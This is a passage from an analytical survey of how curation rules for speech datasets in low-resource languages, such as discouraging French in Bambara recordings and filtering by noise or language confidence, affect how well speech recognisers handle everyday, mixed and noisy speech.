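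SNR gives little information about the kind of noise. A voice detector may well classify a neighbour's conversation as speech, which would make the noise estimate too low and the recording seem cleaner than it is.

The Kenyan app was far stricter, accepting only recordings with an SNR of at least about 40 dB, the level at which speech is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise. Only 140 of the Bambara recordings reached 25 dB, though the two projects may have measured SNR differently. The Kenyan check still missed some noisy recordings, since human reviewers gave background noise as the reason for 30.5% of their rejections.

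### What transcribers write down

A transcript can lose words that are clear in the audio. Bambara has borrowed and reshaped many French words, so under the Bambara guidelines, transcribers write *parce que* ("because") as *paseke* if the speaker pronounces it the Bambara way and the Bamadaba dictionary lists it. Otherwise, they write the tag [cs], for code-switching. In the guidelines' example, *ne ka véhicule* ("my vehicle") becomes *ne ka [cs]*. Numbers spoken in French get the same tag, which would be awkward for a service that needs to record prices or quantities.

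Someone could still transcribe the missing French words from the audio, but the French that facilitators persuaded people not to say was never recorded.

Transcribers on the Kenyan project also marked code-switching, but they wrote out the foreign words between a pair of tags, so anyone using the data can keep or remove them.

For most other features, the Bambara rules are more permissive than the treatment of French suggests:

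| Feature of speech | Treatment in the Bambara dataset |
|---|---|
| French words | Facilitators discouraged them; transcribers wrote [cs] unless the word was in the dictionary and had a Bambara pronunciation |
| Regional accents | The team recorded only in the south |
| Background noise | Facilitators checked for it; transcribers tagged any strong noise that remained |
| Overlapping or inaudible speech | Transcribers wrote a tag in place of the words |
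| Hesitation sounds | Transcribers wrote a tag for "um" |
| Repetitions and stuttering | Transcribers wrote them out in full |
| Grammatical errors and mispronunciations | Transcribers left them uncorrected |
| Contractions | Transcribers wrote them as spoken |
| Slang | No rule in the published guidelines |

The complaint that curation removes code-switching, background noise, slang and ungrammatical sentences therefore applies only partly to this dataset. It holds for code-switching into French and mostly for noise, but not for grammar, because transcribers were told not to correct the speaker.

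Diarra and colleagues also left segments shorter than a second out of human correction, because models already transcribe them accurately and they would distort the error rates. These make up about 259,000 segments, or 30% of the total, and many are greetings or words such as *nka* ("but"). Leaving them out makes sense for scoring, even though quick replies are a large part of conversation. The dataset still includes them with machine-made transcripts.

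### Automatic filters

Projects that collect audio from the web have too much to check by hand, so they rely mostly on software to choose what to keep. He, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe one such pipeline in detail in *Emilia*. They built their dataset for speech generation, in six languages with plenty of data. Because a synthetic voice trained on noisy recordings can sound noisy, their filtering thresholds are probably stricter than a speech recogniser needs.

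The pipeline separates voices from music, splits the audio by speaker, cuts it into segments of 3 to 30 seconds and transcribes them with Whisper. Whisper also predicts each segment's language, and the pipeline discards the segment if the prediction is not one of the six languages or if its confidence is below 80%. The pipeline then discards segments that score below 3.0 on DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts how human listeners would rate a recording's quality on a scale that runs up to 5.

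A third filter checks for signs that the transcript doesn't match the audio. It divides the duration of each segment by the number of characters in its transcript and discards segments with values far outside the usual range for that recording. (The limits are 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the upper and lower quartiles.) This would remove a segment with half of the words missing from its transcript, but it could also remove one in which someone talks very fast or slowly.

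In a trial on 667 hours of audio, earlier steps left 440 hours, and these three filters cut that by 41%, to 258 hours.

Meta's MMS project used a different test for mismatched transcripts. To catch readers who had paraphrased the printed text or added to it, the project trained a recogniser on half of the segments in each New Testament recording, ran it on the other half, and removed segments with a character error rate above 10%. This removed only about 1.7% of the segments. The project also dropped whole recordings with an error rate above 5%. After both steps, 1,107 of the original 1,130 languages remained.

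The MMS method is fairly safe for one person reading a known text. It would be riskier for everyday speech, because a high error rate can mean either that the transcript is wrong or that the speech is hard to recognise. A recogniser trained mostly on young people from the capital might have high error rates for an old man from a distant village, and the filter would then remove his correctly transcribed speech.

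### Whose speech do the filters remove?

No published study seems to have measured which speakers or dialects such filters remove from datasets for low-resource languages. Research on written English is further along. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters on texts in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

The closest measurement for speech concerns people with speech disorders. Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, ran a voice detector on 825,000 English recordings from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of disordered speech. The detector marked about 8,000 of them as containing no speech, but speech therapists who listened to 596 of these heard speech in 47.7%. The error was most common for people with conditions such as Down syndrome, multiple sclerosis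 and surgical removal of the larynx.

Wrongly marking half of 8,000 recordings would affect only about 0.5% of the whole collection, but the losses were concentrated in a few groups. The voice detector would have rejected about 4,000 of the 32,000 recordings made by 20 speakers with the worst-affected conditions, while a more permissive detector would have rejected about 500. Jiang and colleagues decided not to use voice detectors in their curation. The Bambara team used one to cut its recordings into segments, and it discarded about 30% of the recorded time. Much of that was surely silence, but nobody has checked whether some speakers lost more speech than others.

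Language filters probably affect speakers unequally too. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, tested a widely used language identifier on accented speech. On two English test sets, it was right 88% and 73% of the time for mainstream accents, but only 56–57% for second-language accents. For German, accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. The software often misidentified the speech as the speaker's first language, for example labelling Dutch-accented English as Dutch. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) describes the same kind of error in Meta's MMS language identifiers.

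A filter that requires 80% confidence would therefore probably remove more speech from people who learned the language later in life, who make up a good share of Bambara speakers. It would probably also remove more sentences that mix languages. *Investigating model performance in language identification* (2023) cites evidence that identifiers do worse on code-switched speech, and a sentence that is half French and half Bambara has no single correct label. These effects on datasets are inferences, because Bafna and Wiesner measured accuracy rather than how much speech a dataset loses, and they did not test Whisper, which Emilia uses.

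The evidence on audio-quality scores is more reassuring. In *DNSMOS* (2020), the first version of the model ranked English clips much as human listeners did, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.51 for tonal languages, in which pitch can change the meaning of a word, as it can in Bambara. Later versions in the same paper reached at least 0.81 for tonal languages. But a correlation doesn't show whether the model gives some languages consistently lower scores. If it does, a fixed cut-off of 3.0 would penalise them.

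### Reviewers and their votes

People then usually listen to the recordings and accept or reject them. Common Voice validates a clip after two approving votes and moves it to a separate part of the release after two rejections.

Under Mozilla Common Voice's *Contribution Guidelines*, reviewers should accept even fairly loud noise if they can hear every word, and they should be very cautious about rejecting an unfamiliar pronunciation. They should reject a clip if someone else says distinct words in the background, or if the reader adds, drops or contracts a word or needs several attempts at one. Common Voice is more lenient than the Bambara project about noise and accents, but much stricter about disfluencies. *Discussion of new guidelines for recording validation* (2019), the forum thread where volunteers drafted the rules, gives "the Tri- Triassic" as an example of a clip to reject, whereas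 a Bambara transcriber would have written out the false start.

The difference comes from how the two projects get their transcripts. Common Voice uses the sentence on the screen as the transcript, so an extra "Tri-" in the audio would be missing from the text, and rejecting the clip takes less work than correcting the sentence.

Some contributors were still unhappy with the rule. In *Discussion of new guidelines for recording validation*, one asked whether rejecting stuttered words would make it harder for recognisers to understand people who stutter. Another, who cannot pronounce one sound, asked whether there was any point in recording at all. A defender of strict rules replied that "ehhhh" has no meaning, and that engineers could add noise to clean recordings later. Someone else countered that artificial noise misses how often particular sounds occur in real life. A recogniser for people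 driving through rural Chuvashia, a region of Russia, needs recordings with road and car noise. That is a fair point, and people also talk differently when they raise their voices over an engine. Adding traffic noise afterwards would not reproduce that change in their speech.

Reviewers also don't always follow the written rules. In the 2019 thread, one volunteer listed pronunciations by non-native speakers, including "chemical" with the *ch* of "chalk", and asked how others handled them. Another would have rejected nearly all of them, expecting that a different speaker of the same nationality would soon record the sentence correctly. A later participant complained that nobody reads the guidelines. A few forum posts can't show how common such rejections are, but they suggest that whether an accented recording is accepted depends on who reviews it.

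A shortage of reviewers can matter more than the rules. *Pashto Common Voice* reports that volunteers had rejected 4.8% of the Pashto clips and had not finished reviewing 39.2%.

Reviewers on the Kenyan project rejected 6–17% of unscripted recordings, depending on the language, but only 1.5–5% of scripted ones. Wanzare and colleagues attribute the higher rates to disfluencies, code-switching, uneven pace, noise and cut-off answers. Their tally of rejection reasons only partly supports this explanation. Long pauses or slow speech account for 9.4% of all rejections and the wrong language for just 0.06%, but 51% have only a general complaint such as "bad record". Some of those recordings may have been rejected for hesitant or mixed speech, but the complaints are too vague to tell.

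### The case for the rules

Diarra and colleagues wanted their homogeneous data to simplify training and to provide a baseline for languages with little technology of their own. This is a sensible start, because a first model can draft transcripts for the next dataset, as the Bambara model did, and gives later researchers something to compare with. But many languages never get a second dataset, so the simplified baseline may be all they have for years.

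A small, clean dataset can help a great deal. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on their 18-hour corpus and got a WER of 40% across the four languages, while Google's Hindi recogniser averaged 77%. This is better evidence for having data in the right language than for keeping it clean, because the test recordings came from the same collection as the training data and there was no noisier version of the corpus to compare with.

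A more direct test comes from Banga, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Monsoon*, a framework for collecting conversations in 50 languages. They compared two ways of processing recordings made with the same topics, pairings and devices. One set of 1,000 hours had only a language check and a single round of human transcription. The other went through software checks, five levels of transcript review and a selection step that favoured rare words. Whisper models trained on the carefully processed speech had error rates 10–39% lower in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. (The measure ignores differences that don't change the content, as judged by a large language model.)

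That is a large gain, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of better transcripts from the effect of removing bad audio. It also compares equal hours of speech without accounting for the extra work of collecting and checking it. About a third of the recorded audio failed the checks, and the team selected each final corpus from a pool roughly ten times as large. The pipeline deliberately kept some noisy and short clips rather than trying to make the speech uniform, and reviewers checked the points where speakers switched languages. Monsoon's results therefore support careful transcription but give little reason to tell people to avoid French.

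Unsettled spelling is another reason for strict rules. If transcribers spell the same word in three ways, the model has to learn all three, and the scorer will count a reasonable answer as an error. Mixing languages makes this worse. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that nine linguists working on Akan, a language of Ghana, first had to agree on how to spell English words in Akan sentences. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, Gatere (2026) found that inconsistent spelling and labels for non-speech sounds can make a language hard to model even with hundreds of hours of recordings. Gatere cleaned up such defects but avoided broadly removing valid speech that was merely difficult. Spelling problems justify rules about how to write French words, and perhaps a tag as a stopgap, but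 they don't justify stopping people from saying those words.

Few people are trained to transcribe languages such as Bambara, and this is a better argument for limiting what people record. Wanzare and colleagues found that noise and overlapping speech slowed transcription, while code-switching, repetitions and unfinished sentences made it harder to preserve the speaker's meaning. A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between a large amount of tidy speech and a smaller amount of messy speech, and it is not obvious in advance which would produce the better recogniser.

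Privacy is also a reason for some of the rules, though not for excluding sounds such as motorbikes or birdsong. A relative talking in the next room has not agreed to appear in a public dataset, and *SteerDuplex* (2026), an English-language speech dialogue project, barred bystanders' speech from contributors' recordings. Keren and colleagues asked people not to mention full names, phone numbers, addresses, health, sexual orientation or political affiliation, whether their own or anyone else's. This is reasonable for an open dataset, but it excludes much of what people talk about at home. It also excludes the names, numbers and symptoms that a clinic's telephone service would most need to recognise.

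The last argument for curation is that it can limit how much of a dominant neighbouring language enters the data. Many people regard Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi as uneducated or rural forms of Hindi, and Kumar and colleagues report that speakers hesitate to use them in public, especially when someone is recording. Without some selection, the team might have collected a good deal of Hindi. *Oral to Web* (2026), a project on minority languages in Bangladesh, had a second speaker from each community check in the field that code-switching with Bengali had not unduly influenced the data. Some of its languages have very few recorded speakers, and one has only a single speaker, so one person's habit of mixing languages could represent the whole language in the data.

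This argument is strong when the goal is to document a language, but weaker when it is to build a recogniser, because speakers of a language under pressure are often bilingual. If the software works only when they avoid Hindi, they may find it easier to use a Hindi recogniser instead. Bambara is in a stronger position than these languages, and Diarra and colleagues do not give protecting the language as a reason for discouraging French.

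## Do models trained on curated speech fail on everyday speech?

Models trained on curated speech usually make more errors on everyday speech than on recordings like their training data. Curation rules can make a dataset cheaper to build and a model easier to train, but people speaking in everyday settings, such as on a call to a helpline, don't follow those rules. It is harder to tell how many of the extra errors the rules cause, because datasets that differ in curation almost always differ in size, subject matter and speakers too.

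### How curation leads to errors

If a caller says *ne ka véhicule* ("my vehicle"), the transcribers of the Bambara part of African Next Voices would write *ne ka [cs]*. A model trained on such transcripts learns to transcribe French-sounding speech as *[cs]*, so it never learns to write *véhicule*.

If the test set follows the same guidelines, its reference transcript is also *ne ka [cs]*, so the output matches and the WER is 0%. Deleting the tag from both texts before scoring would also give 0%. Compared with what the caller actually said, the same output has one error in three words, a WER of 33%. Even that understates the damage, because the helpline needs the missing word to know what the call is about.

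*Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (Mensah, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Akan speech recognisers, which had no tag for foreign words, often dropped the English parts of a sentence or wrote them as strings of Akan sounds. They also got unfamiliar names wrong. A Whisper model wrote "Nebukadnezar" as "Neburankan", which looks like a real name, while a wav2vec 2.0 model wrote "NebukaX", which is obviously wrong.

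Background noise and overlapping voices also cause errors. A model trained almost entirely on recordings of one clear voice has few examples from which to learn to tell speech from other sounds, such as a passing motorbike. Overlapping voices are harder still, because the model produces a single line of text and the curated Bambara transcripts replace overlapping speech with a tag. Pretraining on varied audio probably helps with noise, but it can't supply the words missing from those transcripts.

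Teams can easily miss these errors because they usually take the test set from the same collection as the training data. Diarra and colleagues fine-tuned a Bambara model on 98 hours of curated speech, and its WER on test recordings from that collection fell from 43% to 29%. On Nyana-Eval, a small mixed test set with clips from radio and street interviews, WER fell only from 41% to 36%. The mixed set was slightly easier for the model than the curated recordings before fine-tuning, but seven points harder afterwards. Testing only on the curated recordings would have made the improvement look about three times as large as it was on the mixed set.

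### Error rates in actual use

The error rate that users experience is an average over the kinds of speech they produce:

WER in use = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Each w is the share of all spoken words that occur in one kind of speech, and each e is the model's WER on that kind. The numbers in this example are invented. Model A was trained on curated speech and model B on everyday speech.

| Kind of speech | Share of words, city helpline | Share of words, rural helpline | WER of model A | WER of model B |
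|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bambara only, in a quiet place | 50% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Bambara mixed with French | 30% | 15% | 45% | 35% |
| Noisy or overlapping | 20% | 5% | 60% | 45% |

A curated test set contains only the kind of speech in the top row, on which model A is five points better than model B. B is better on the city helpline, with an average of 32.0% against A's 35.5%, but A is better on the rural helpline, with 25.8% against B's 27.5%. Which model is better depends on how callers talk, and a project can find that out only by recording some of them.

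### The Bambara comparison

RobotsMali, the Bamako laboratory that built both large Bambara datasets, has published the most direct comparison of curated and everyday training data for the language. It started with a model, v0, that it had trained on 30 hours of stories told by griots, West Africa's oral historians. It made v1 by fine-tuning v0 on 33 hours of Kunkado, the radio dataset with the French and the interruptions left in, and v2 by fine-tuning v0 on the 98 hours of curated speech. It later made v3 by fine-tuning v2 on the same 33 hours of Kunkado.

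The table gives their word error rates on three test sets. Diarra and colleagues report the results for Kunkado and Nyana-Eval. The last column comes from *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), in which Diallo, Diarra and colleagues tested 37 models on a one-hour studio recording of one man reading Mali's constitution.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Kunkado test set | Nyana-Eval | Constitution |
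|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Griot stories only | 46.91% | 40.75% | 55.79% |
| v1 | + 33 hours of radio | 39.13% | 39.44% | 61.14% |
| v2 | + 98 hours of curated speech | 44.47% | 36.07% | 49.42% |
| v3 | + 98 hours of curated speech, then 33 hours of radio | 37.12% | 32.33% | 48.32% |

On five hours of radio from Kunkado, v1 had a WER 5.3 points lower than v2's, with a third as much new training data. Critics of curation would predict this result, but v1 also had advantages unrelated to how people talk. The test recordings came from the same four broadcasters as its training data, and Kunkado doesn't identify its speakers, so the same presenters may well appear in both. The transcribers also followed the same conventions for both, spelling French words in French. v2 had learned to replace most French words with a tag, so some of its errors come from a different transcription rule and would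 have occurred on studio recordings too.

On Nyana-Eval, v2's WER was 3.4 points lower than v1's, but human judges preferred v1. Madani Amadou Tall, a member of the team, led the human evaluation, which scored each transcript from 0 (barely understandable) to 3 (accurate in both words and meaning). V1 got 59.5 points out of a possible 135, the highest score of any model and slightly ahead of v2, but its average of 1.3 per clip is still low. Tall found v1 better at handling hesitations, proper names, French and overlapping voices.

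Human judgements of a transcript can differ from its word error rate (WER) because WER counts every word equally. Missing the name of a village raises WER as much as getting a small grammatical word wrong, but the missing name matters much more to a reader. For a helpline, the human judgements are probably the more relevant measure.

Still, Nyana-Eval is far too small to be conclusive. It has 45 clips totalling three minutes. At about 150 words a minute, that is roughly 450 words, and v2's lead is about 15 words. Fifteen clips come from Kunkado's own test set, which favours v1 and could by itself explain the judges' slight preference for it. Another fifteen are street interviews, and the last fifteen are readings from books, so a third of the test isn't spontaneous speech. V2 had the lower WER even though none of the clips come from the curated dataset, but it also had three times as much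 new training data as v1.

The comparison is also a weak test of the effect of noise, because the two datasets have similar signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). Estimated by the same method, the SNR is above 15 dB in 72% of the curated recordings and 69% of the Kunkado segments. Radio stations have good microphones, and their music and background sounds are much quieter than the voices. If v1 learned anything from the radio data that it could not have learned from the curated data, it was more likely how to handle French, hesitations and interruptions than how to handle noise.

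The v3 results are the strongest evidence for including everyday speech. Adding Kunkado to v2 lowered its WER from 44.47% to 37.12% on the radio test and from 36.07% to 32.33% on Nyana-Eval. No control model was trained on 33 more hours of curated speech instead, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind. That is unlikely to explain much of the gain on radio, because starting from v0, 98 hours of curated speech lowered the WER by only 2.4 points, while 33 hours of Kunkado lowered it by 7.8.

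Adding Kunkado to v0 lowered the WER on Nyana-Eval by 1.3 points, and adding it to v2 lowered the WER by 3.7 points. Perhaps messy speech helps a model more once it has been trained on clean speech, which would give projects a reason to collect both. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test audio is only three minutes long.

The constitution is a useful check because it is very different from radio chat, with formal vocabulary, no French and hardly any noise. On this text, the radio data made v0 5.3 points worse, while the curated data made it 6.4 points better. Adding Kunkado to v2 did no harm, and v3 was about a point better. So 33 hours of everyday speech can't replace curated data if people will use the recogniser for formal texts.

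All four models still got about half of the words wrong in a studio recording. Some of those errors are trivial. In one example from Diallo and colleagues, a model wrote the compound for "judicial power" as two words, in a sentence with a WER of 85.7% but a CER of only 5.9%. But v1 also had the highest CER of the four models, at 27.7%, so spacing errors alone don't explain its poor result.

### What the radio data needed first

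Kunkado also provides some support for the opposing view. The first models Diarra and colleagues trained on it rarely got below a WER of 70%, which they put down to inconsistent numbers, tags and French in the transcripts.

To save time, transcribers wrote numbers as digits, whichever language the speaker used. In one clip, a speaker gives what seems to be a phone number in Bambara, then repeats it in French. The transcript has "76 64 10 10" both times, so a model would have to learn that "76" can stand for *bi wolonwula ni wɔɔrɔ* or *soixante-seize*. Transcribers also put double underscores around French words and used 13 tags for things such as laughter, music and prayers. A model trained on 33 hours of speech gets few examples of each.

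The team then used software to simplify the transcripts, writing out numbers in the language the speaker had used, deleting underscores and punctuation, and keeping only a few of the tags. After that, v1 and v3 reached the error rates in the table. Part of the drop from 70% may come from easier scoring, since the team simplified the reference transcripts in the same way.

This is good evidence for consistent transcription, which is one purpose of curation, but much weaker evidence for restricting what people say, because the French words stayed in both the audio and the text. The team does conclude that everyday speech needs considerably more data and engineering before a model handles it well. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* similarly found that models needed fewer hours to reach stable results on read speech than on conversational or noisy speech.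 A project that can collect only 30 hours might reasonably prefer tidy recordings, at least at first.

### Read and unscripted speech in South Africa

A cross-corpus test trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another, so the test set follows different rules from the training data. Marivate and colleagues did this with Swivuriso, which has scripted and unscripted speech, and NCHLT, an older corpus of read sentences in South African languages. They fine-tuned one Whisper model on each dataset and tested both models on both datasets.

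| Training data | WER on Swivuriso | WER on NCHLT |
|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso | 24% | 29% |
| NCHLT | 71% | 14% |

The model trained on read speech had an error rate of 14% on its own test set and 71% on Swivuriso. The error rate of the model trained on Swivuriso rose only from 24% on its own test set to 29% on the older corpus of read speech. Marivate and colleagues conclude that Swivuriso acts as a "linguistic superset" of the older corpus.

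Comparing a model's error rate on its own dataset with its error rate on another mixes how well the model transfers with how hard each test set is, so it is safer to compare both models on the same test set. On Swivuriso, the NCHLT model's error rate is three times that of the Swivuriso model. On NCHLT, the Swivuriso model's error rate is twice that of the NCHLT model. Each model is at a disadvantage on the other's dataset, but the disadvantage is larger for the NCHLT model, which was trained on read sentences.

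Speaking style is only one possible reason, because the two datasets also differ in speakers, microphones, transcription and topics, with a good deal of farming and health in Swivuriso. Clip length may also matter a lot. NCHLT has 560 hours of speech in about 441,000 clips, which average under five seconds, while Swivuriso's average 22 seconds. Both models trained for 2,000 steps with 64 clips per step. At average clip lengths, the NCHLT model heard about 160 hours of speech and the Swivuriso model about 800. A model fine-tuned on five-second sentences may also stop transcribing too early when someone talks for half a minute, and each missing word counts as an error. Nobody has tested how much of the 71% this explains, but cutting the Swivuriso clips into short pieces and scoring them again would be an easy test.

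The difficulty of the test set seems to explain little. In a separate experiment, Marivate and colleagues cut both datasets to about six hours per language and trained models on each. Error rates for the Swivuriso sample were only two points higher with one type of model and four points higher with another.

Swivuriso is itself a curated dataset. Its unscripted speech consists of answers to prompts, which are quite different from speech in a family argument or at a market. The test therefore shows that models trained on a narrow corpus of read speech transcribe a broader corpus poorly, but it didn't include speech messier than Swivuriso's.

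Unscripted speech wasn't always harder to transcribe once a model had trained on it. Marivate and colleagues also scored the scripted and unscripted parts of Swivuriso separately, with models that had trained on both:

| Language | WER, scripted | WER, unscripted |
|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Sesotho | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| Tshivenda | 6.7% | 15.2% |

In isiZulu and Sesotho, read sentences had more errors than unscripted speech. The team blames faulty reference transcripts, because it had scraped many of the sentences from the web. In one case, the speaker translated an English prompt into isiZulu while reading, so the scorer counted the model's correct isiZulu transcription as wrong. Scripts normally serve as reliable transcripts, but here they often didn't match the speech. Tshivenda showed the more familiar pattern, with a scripted error rate less than half the unscripted one.

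*AfriVox-v2* (2026), a benchmark of African speech recorded outside controlled settings, reports a similar exception. In Kinyarwanda and Swahili, some models did better on these recordings than on an earlier, mostly read test set, probably because they had trained on similar speech. A model's training data seems to matter at least as much as the difficulty of the speech.

### Monsoon and IndicWhisper

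In the largest comparison, from India, Banga and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on Monsoon's recordings of paired strangers chatting by phone, using about 3,500 hours per language. They compared it with IndicWhisper, which has the same architecture but was trained on about 10,700 hours of public datasets, most of them read speech. As in Monsoon's other tests, the error rates exclude differences that don't change the content.

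IndicWhisper and Monsoon performed about equally on test sets from the same sources as IndicWhisper's training data. Monsoon was ahead in Gujarati and Telugu and within a point of IndicWhisper in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, while IndicWhisper was clearly ahead only in Tamil. On two collections of mostly spontaneous speech that neither model had trained on, IndicWhisper's error rate was above 32% in every language, while Monsoon's was below 17%, with gaps of 20 to 44 points between the models.

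This avoids a weakness of the Bambara and South African tests, because neither model was trained on speech from the same source as the conversational test sets. The models still differed in more than the style of their training speech. IndicWhisper's 10,700 hours cover all of its languages together, so it probably had less speech per language than Monsoon's 3,500 hours. Monsoon's transcripts had also gone through five levels of review, and the two teams trained their models differently.

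Monsoon's other experiments give some idea of how much these differences matter. With equal hours and the same kind of conversation, careful processing cut errors by 10–39%. Going from 1,000 hours to the full corpus cut them by another 11–14% on one of the conversational test sets. Combining the largest of each gives a reduction of about 48%. Monsoon's error rate is below 17% and at least 20 points lower than IndicWhisper's, which is a larger reduction of at least 54%, so speaking style may also have an effect. This calculation is rough because it uses the largest reductions from a few languages and assumes that IndicWhisper's data resembles Monsoon's less processed recordings.

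### Akan across four kinds of speech

Mensah and colleagues tested seven existing Akan models on four datasets. UGSpeechData contains spontaneous descriptions of pictures. The Common Voice recordings are sentences read by nine volunteers, the Bible recordings have a single male narrator, and the finance dataset has phrases under five seconds long for use in financial services. The table gives approximate word error rates for four of the models.

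| Training data | Pictures | Common Voice | Bible | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | under 40% | 69% | 70% | 86% |
| Common Voice | 80% | 82% | 47% | 95% |
| Bible | 80% | 64% | 37% | not tested |
| Finance | over 90% | 98% | 95% | 10% |

The finance model was almost perfect by Akan standards on its own data but unusable on everything else, the clearest case where a good test score did not predict performance in wider use. The Bible model did badly on spontaneous speech, as expected, but it had the lowest error rate of any tested model on Common Voice, lower even than that of the model trained on Common Voice.

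Models trained on spontaneous speech also did badly on finance. The picture model got 86% of the words wrong, and two Whisper models trained on the same picture descriptions had error rates above 100% because they produced long stretches of irrelevant text. People describing pictures seldom mention account balances, so a dataset of spontaneous speech can still lack the words that a service needs.

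These results concern mismatch in general and provide little evidence about curation. The models differ in architecture, size and hours of training, and one of the seven was trained on undisclosed data. The picture test has only 120 clips, but the table is precise enough to show that Akan recognisers transfer poorly between uses.

*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) found the same in a more practical setting. Bible readings are the largest transcribed source for the Ghanaian languages it covers, and models fine-tuned on them did worse on young people's speech about health. Gemma 4, a general model from Google that the researchers had not fine-tuned on the Bible, also did slightly worse on the health recordings, by a few points at most. Some of the difference therefore comes from the health recordings being harder, and the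 rest probably comes from the fine-tuned models learning the vocabulary and sound of scripture.

### Adding one kind of speech to another

Most projects can use both curated and everyday speech. The effect of adding some of one to the other depends on how much data a project already has.

*Training Autoregressive Speech Recognition Models with Limited in-domain Supervision* (2022) tested whether adding read speech to the training data helps models recognize Swahili conversations. With ten minutes of transcribed conversation, a model had a word error rate (WER) above 100%, and adding read speech lowered it to 61.7%. With an hour of conversation, adding read speech lowered WER by about ten points. Once the model had all the available conversational data, adding read speech made it worse. *Improving Children's Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Self-supervised Adult Speech Representations* (2022)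 found that training on more scripted recordings of children speaking English made the model better at scripted speech at every age, but worse at spontaneous speech.

The case for read speech is good at the start of a project but weakens as the project collects more conversation. A team that keeps adding read sentences because they are cheap to collect could eventually make its helpline worse.

Adding spontaneous speech to the training data can help a great deal even when its transcripts are imperfect. In a dataset of Puno Quechua, a language of Peru, humans had validated only 14.7% of the spontaneous recordings. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) reports that when the team also trained on machine-made transcripts of this kind of speech, the WER on spontaneous speech fell from 26.2% to 17.1% for one small model and from 21.6% to 13.9% for another. The larger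 training set may explain part of the gain. Still, waiting for perfect transcripts would have excluded most of the natural speech in the collection and left the models worse. Even with the added data, the models did less well on recordings from outside the collection.

Fine-tuning on everyday speech can make a model worse at read speech. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model from Meta's Omnilingual project on WAXAL's spontaneous descriptions of pictures. On read sentences, its average WER across six languages rose from 36.7% to 42.0%, and it got worse in five of the six. The original model may have trained on recordings from the same collection as the test sentences, which would exaggerate the loss. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of research on mixed-language speech, describes the same risk in fine-tuning on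 mixed sentences, which can make a model worse at each language alone because it overwrites some of what the model learned earlier.

The loss isn't inevitable. One remedy in the review penalises the model during fine-tuning if its predictions drift too far from the original model's. This worked better than simple fine-tuning on both mixed-language and single-language tests. When Banga and colleagues fine-tuned a model already specialised for Indian languages on Monsoon's Hindi conversations, its error rate on read Hindi rose by at most 0.4 points. Mixing some of the old training data into the new is another standard precaution.

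### Which experiments isolate curation?

To measure the effect of a curation rule, an experiment should change only that rule and keep the amount of speech, the speakers, the topics, the model and the training the same. It should also test the models on speech that was not filtered by the rule. The comparisons of the Bambara models, Swivuriso and NCHLT, Monsoon and IndicWhisper, and the Akan models all change several things at once. They can show that a model fails on unfamiliar speech, but not how much of the failure is due to curation.

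Monsoon's comparison of two processing methods comes closer, but it says nothing about speaking style, since people talked just as freely in both versions.

The cleanest test of a single curation rule uses Japanese, which has plenty of data. Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, trained a model on 90,000 hours of speech from the internet and its accompanying text. They then transcribed all the speech with the model and calculated the character error rate (CER) between its output and the original text. A high CER suggests that the original text is wrong, so they removed clips with a CER above a set limit and continued training on the rest. They tried eleven limits, from keeping only exact matches to keeping everything, with the same model and number of training steps each time.

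Moderate filtering worked best. Limits of 20–40% reduced errors by up to 6.4% compared with the model before this stage, while limits of 10% or less helped little. According to Matsuura and Mimura, this is because a very strict filter also removes clips with correct text but hard-to-recognise speech, leaving the model with too much easy speech.

A further experiment supports them. They drew 500,000 clips at random from the data left by each of four filters, fine-tuned the model on each set, and tested it on people talking in cafés, in museums and beside roads. With clips from the strictest filter, the CER was 38.4%. With clips from a filter set at 30%, it was 36.7%. Without any of this fine-tuning, it was 37.0%, so training on only the most perfectly matched clips made the model slightly worse at noisy speech. (Exact matches are probably shorter on average, in which case the hours weren't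 quite equal.)

The differences are small, and they come from a dataset more than a hundred times as large as the two big Bambara datasets combined. The experiment also tested only a software filter, not the effect of asking speakers to avoid another language. But the same design would work for Bambara. A team could train one model on Kunkado segments without any French and another on an equal number of hours with the French left in, matching the programmes and topics as far as possible. It could then test both models on helpline calls with every word transcribed, including *véhicule*.

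## How accurately do today's systems transcribe mixed and unscripted speech?

Several teams have tested recognisers on speech that wasn't recorded for a dataset, mostly from YouTube. These tests can't isolate the effect of a curation rule, but they give some idea of how well systems from 2026 transcribe people speaking freely. Even the best system for a language typically gets a quarter to a half of the words wrong in mixed African speech, though only about a tenth in Vietnamese.

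### Measuring how much people mix languages

*AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) is probably the broadest test of naturally mixed African speech. It draws on 61 hours of talk in 16 African languages and varieties, collected from YouTube and podcasts. Bilingual annotators picked recordings in which people switch languages, and the team then joined short segments into clips of up to 40 seconds to raise the chance of catching a switch. The clips therefore can't show how common switching is in any of these languages.

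Ashungafac and colleagues describe the mixing with two measures. A switch point is a word in a different language from the word before it. The Code-Mixing Index (CMI) measures how evenly the languages share the words:

CMI = 100 × (1 − max(w) / (n − u))

Here n is the number of words, u is the number that belong to no particular language, and max(w) is the number in the most common language. The CMI is 0 for a clip in one language and 50 for a clip split evenly between two.

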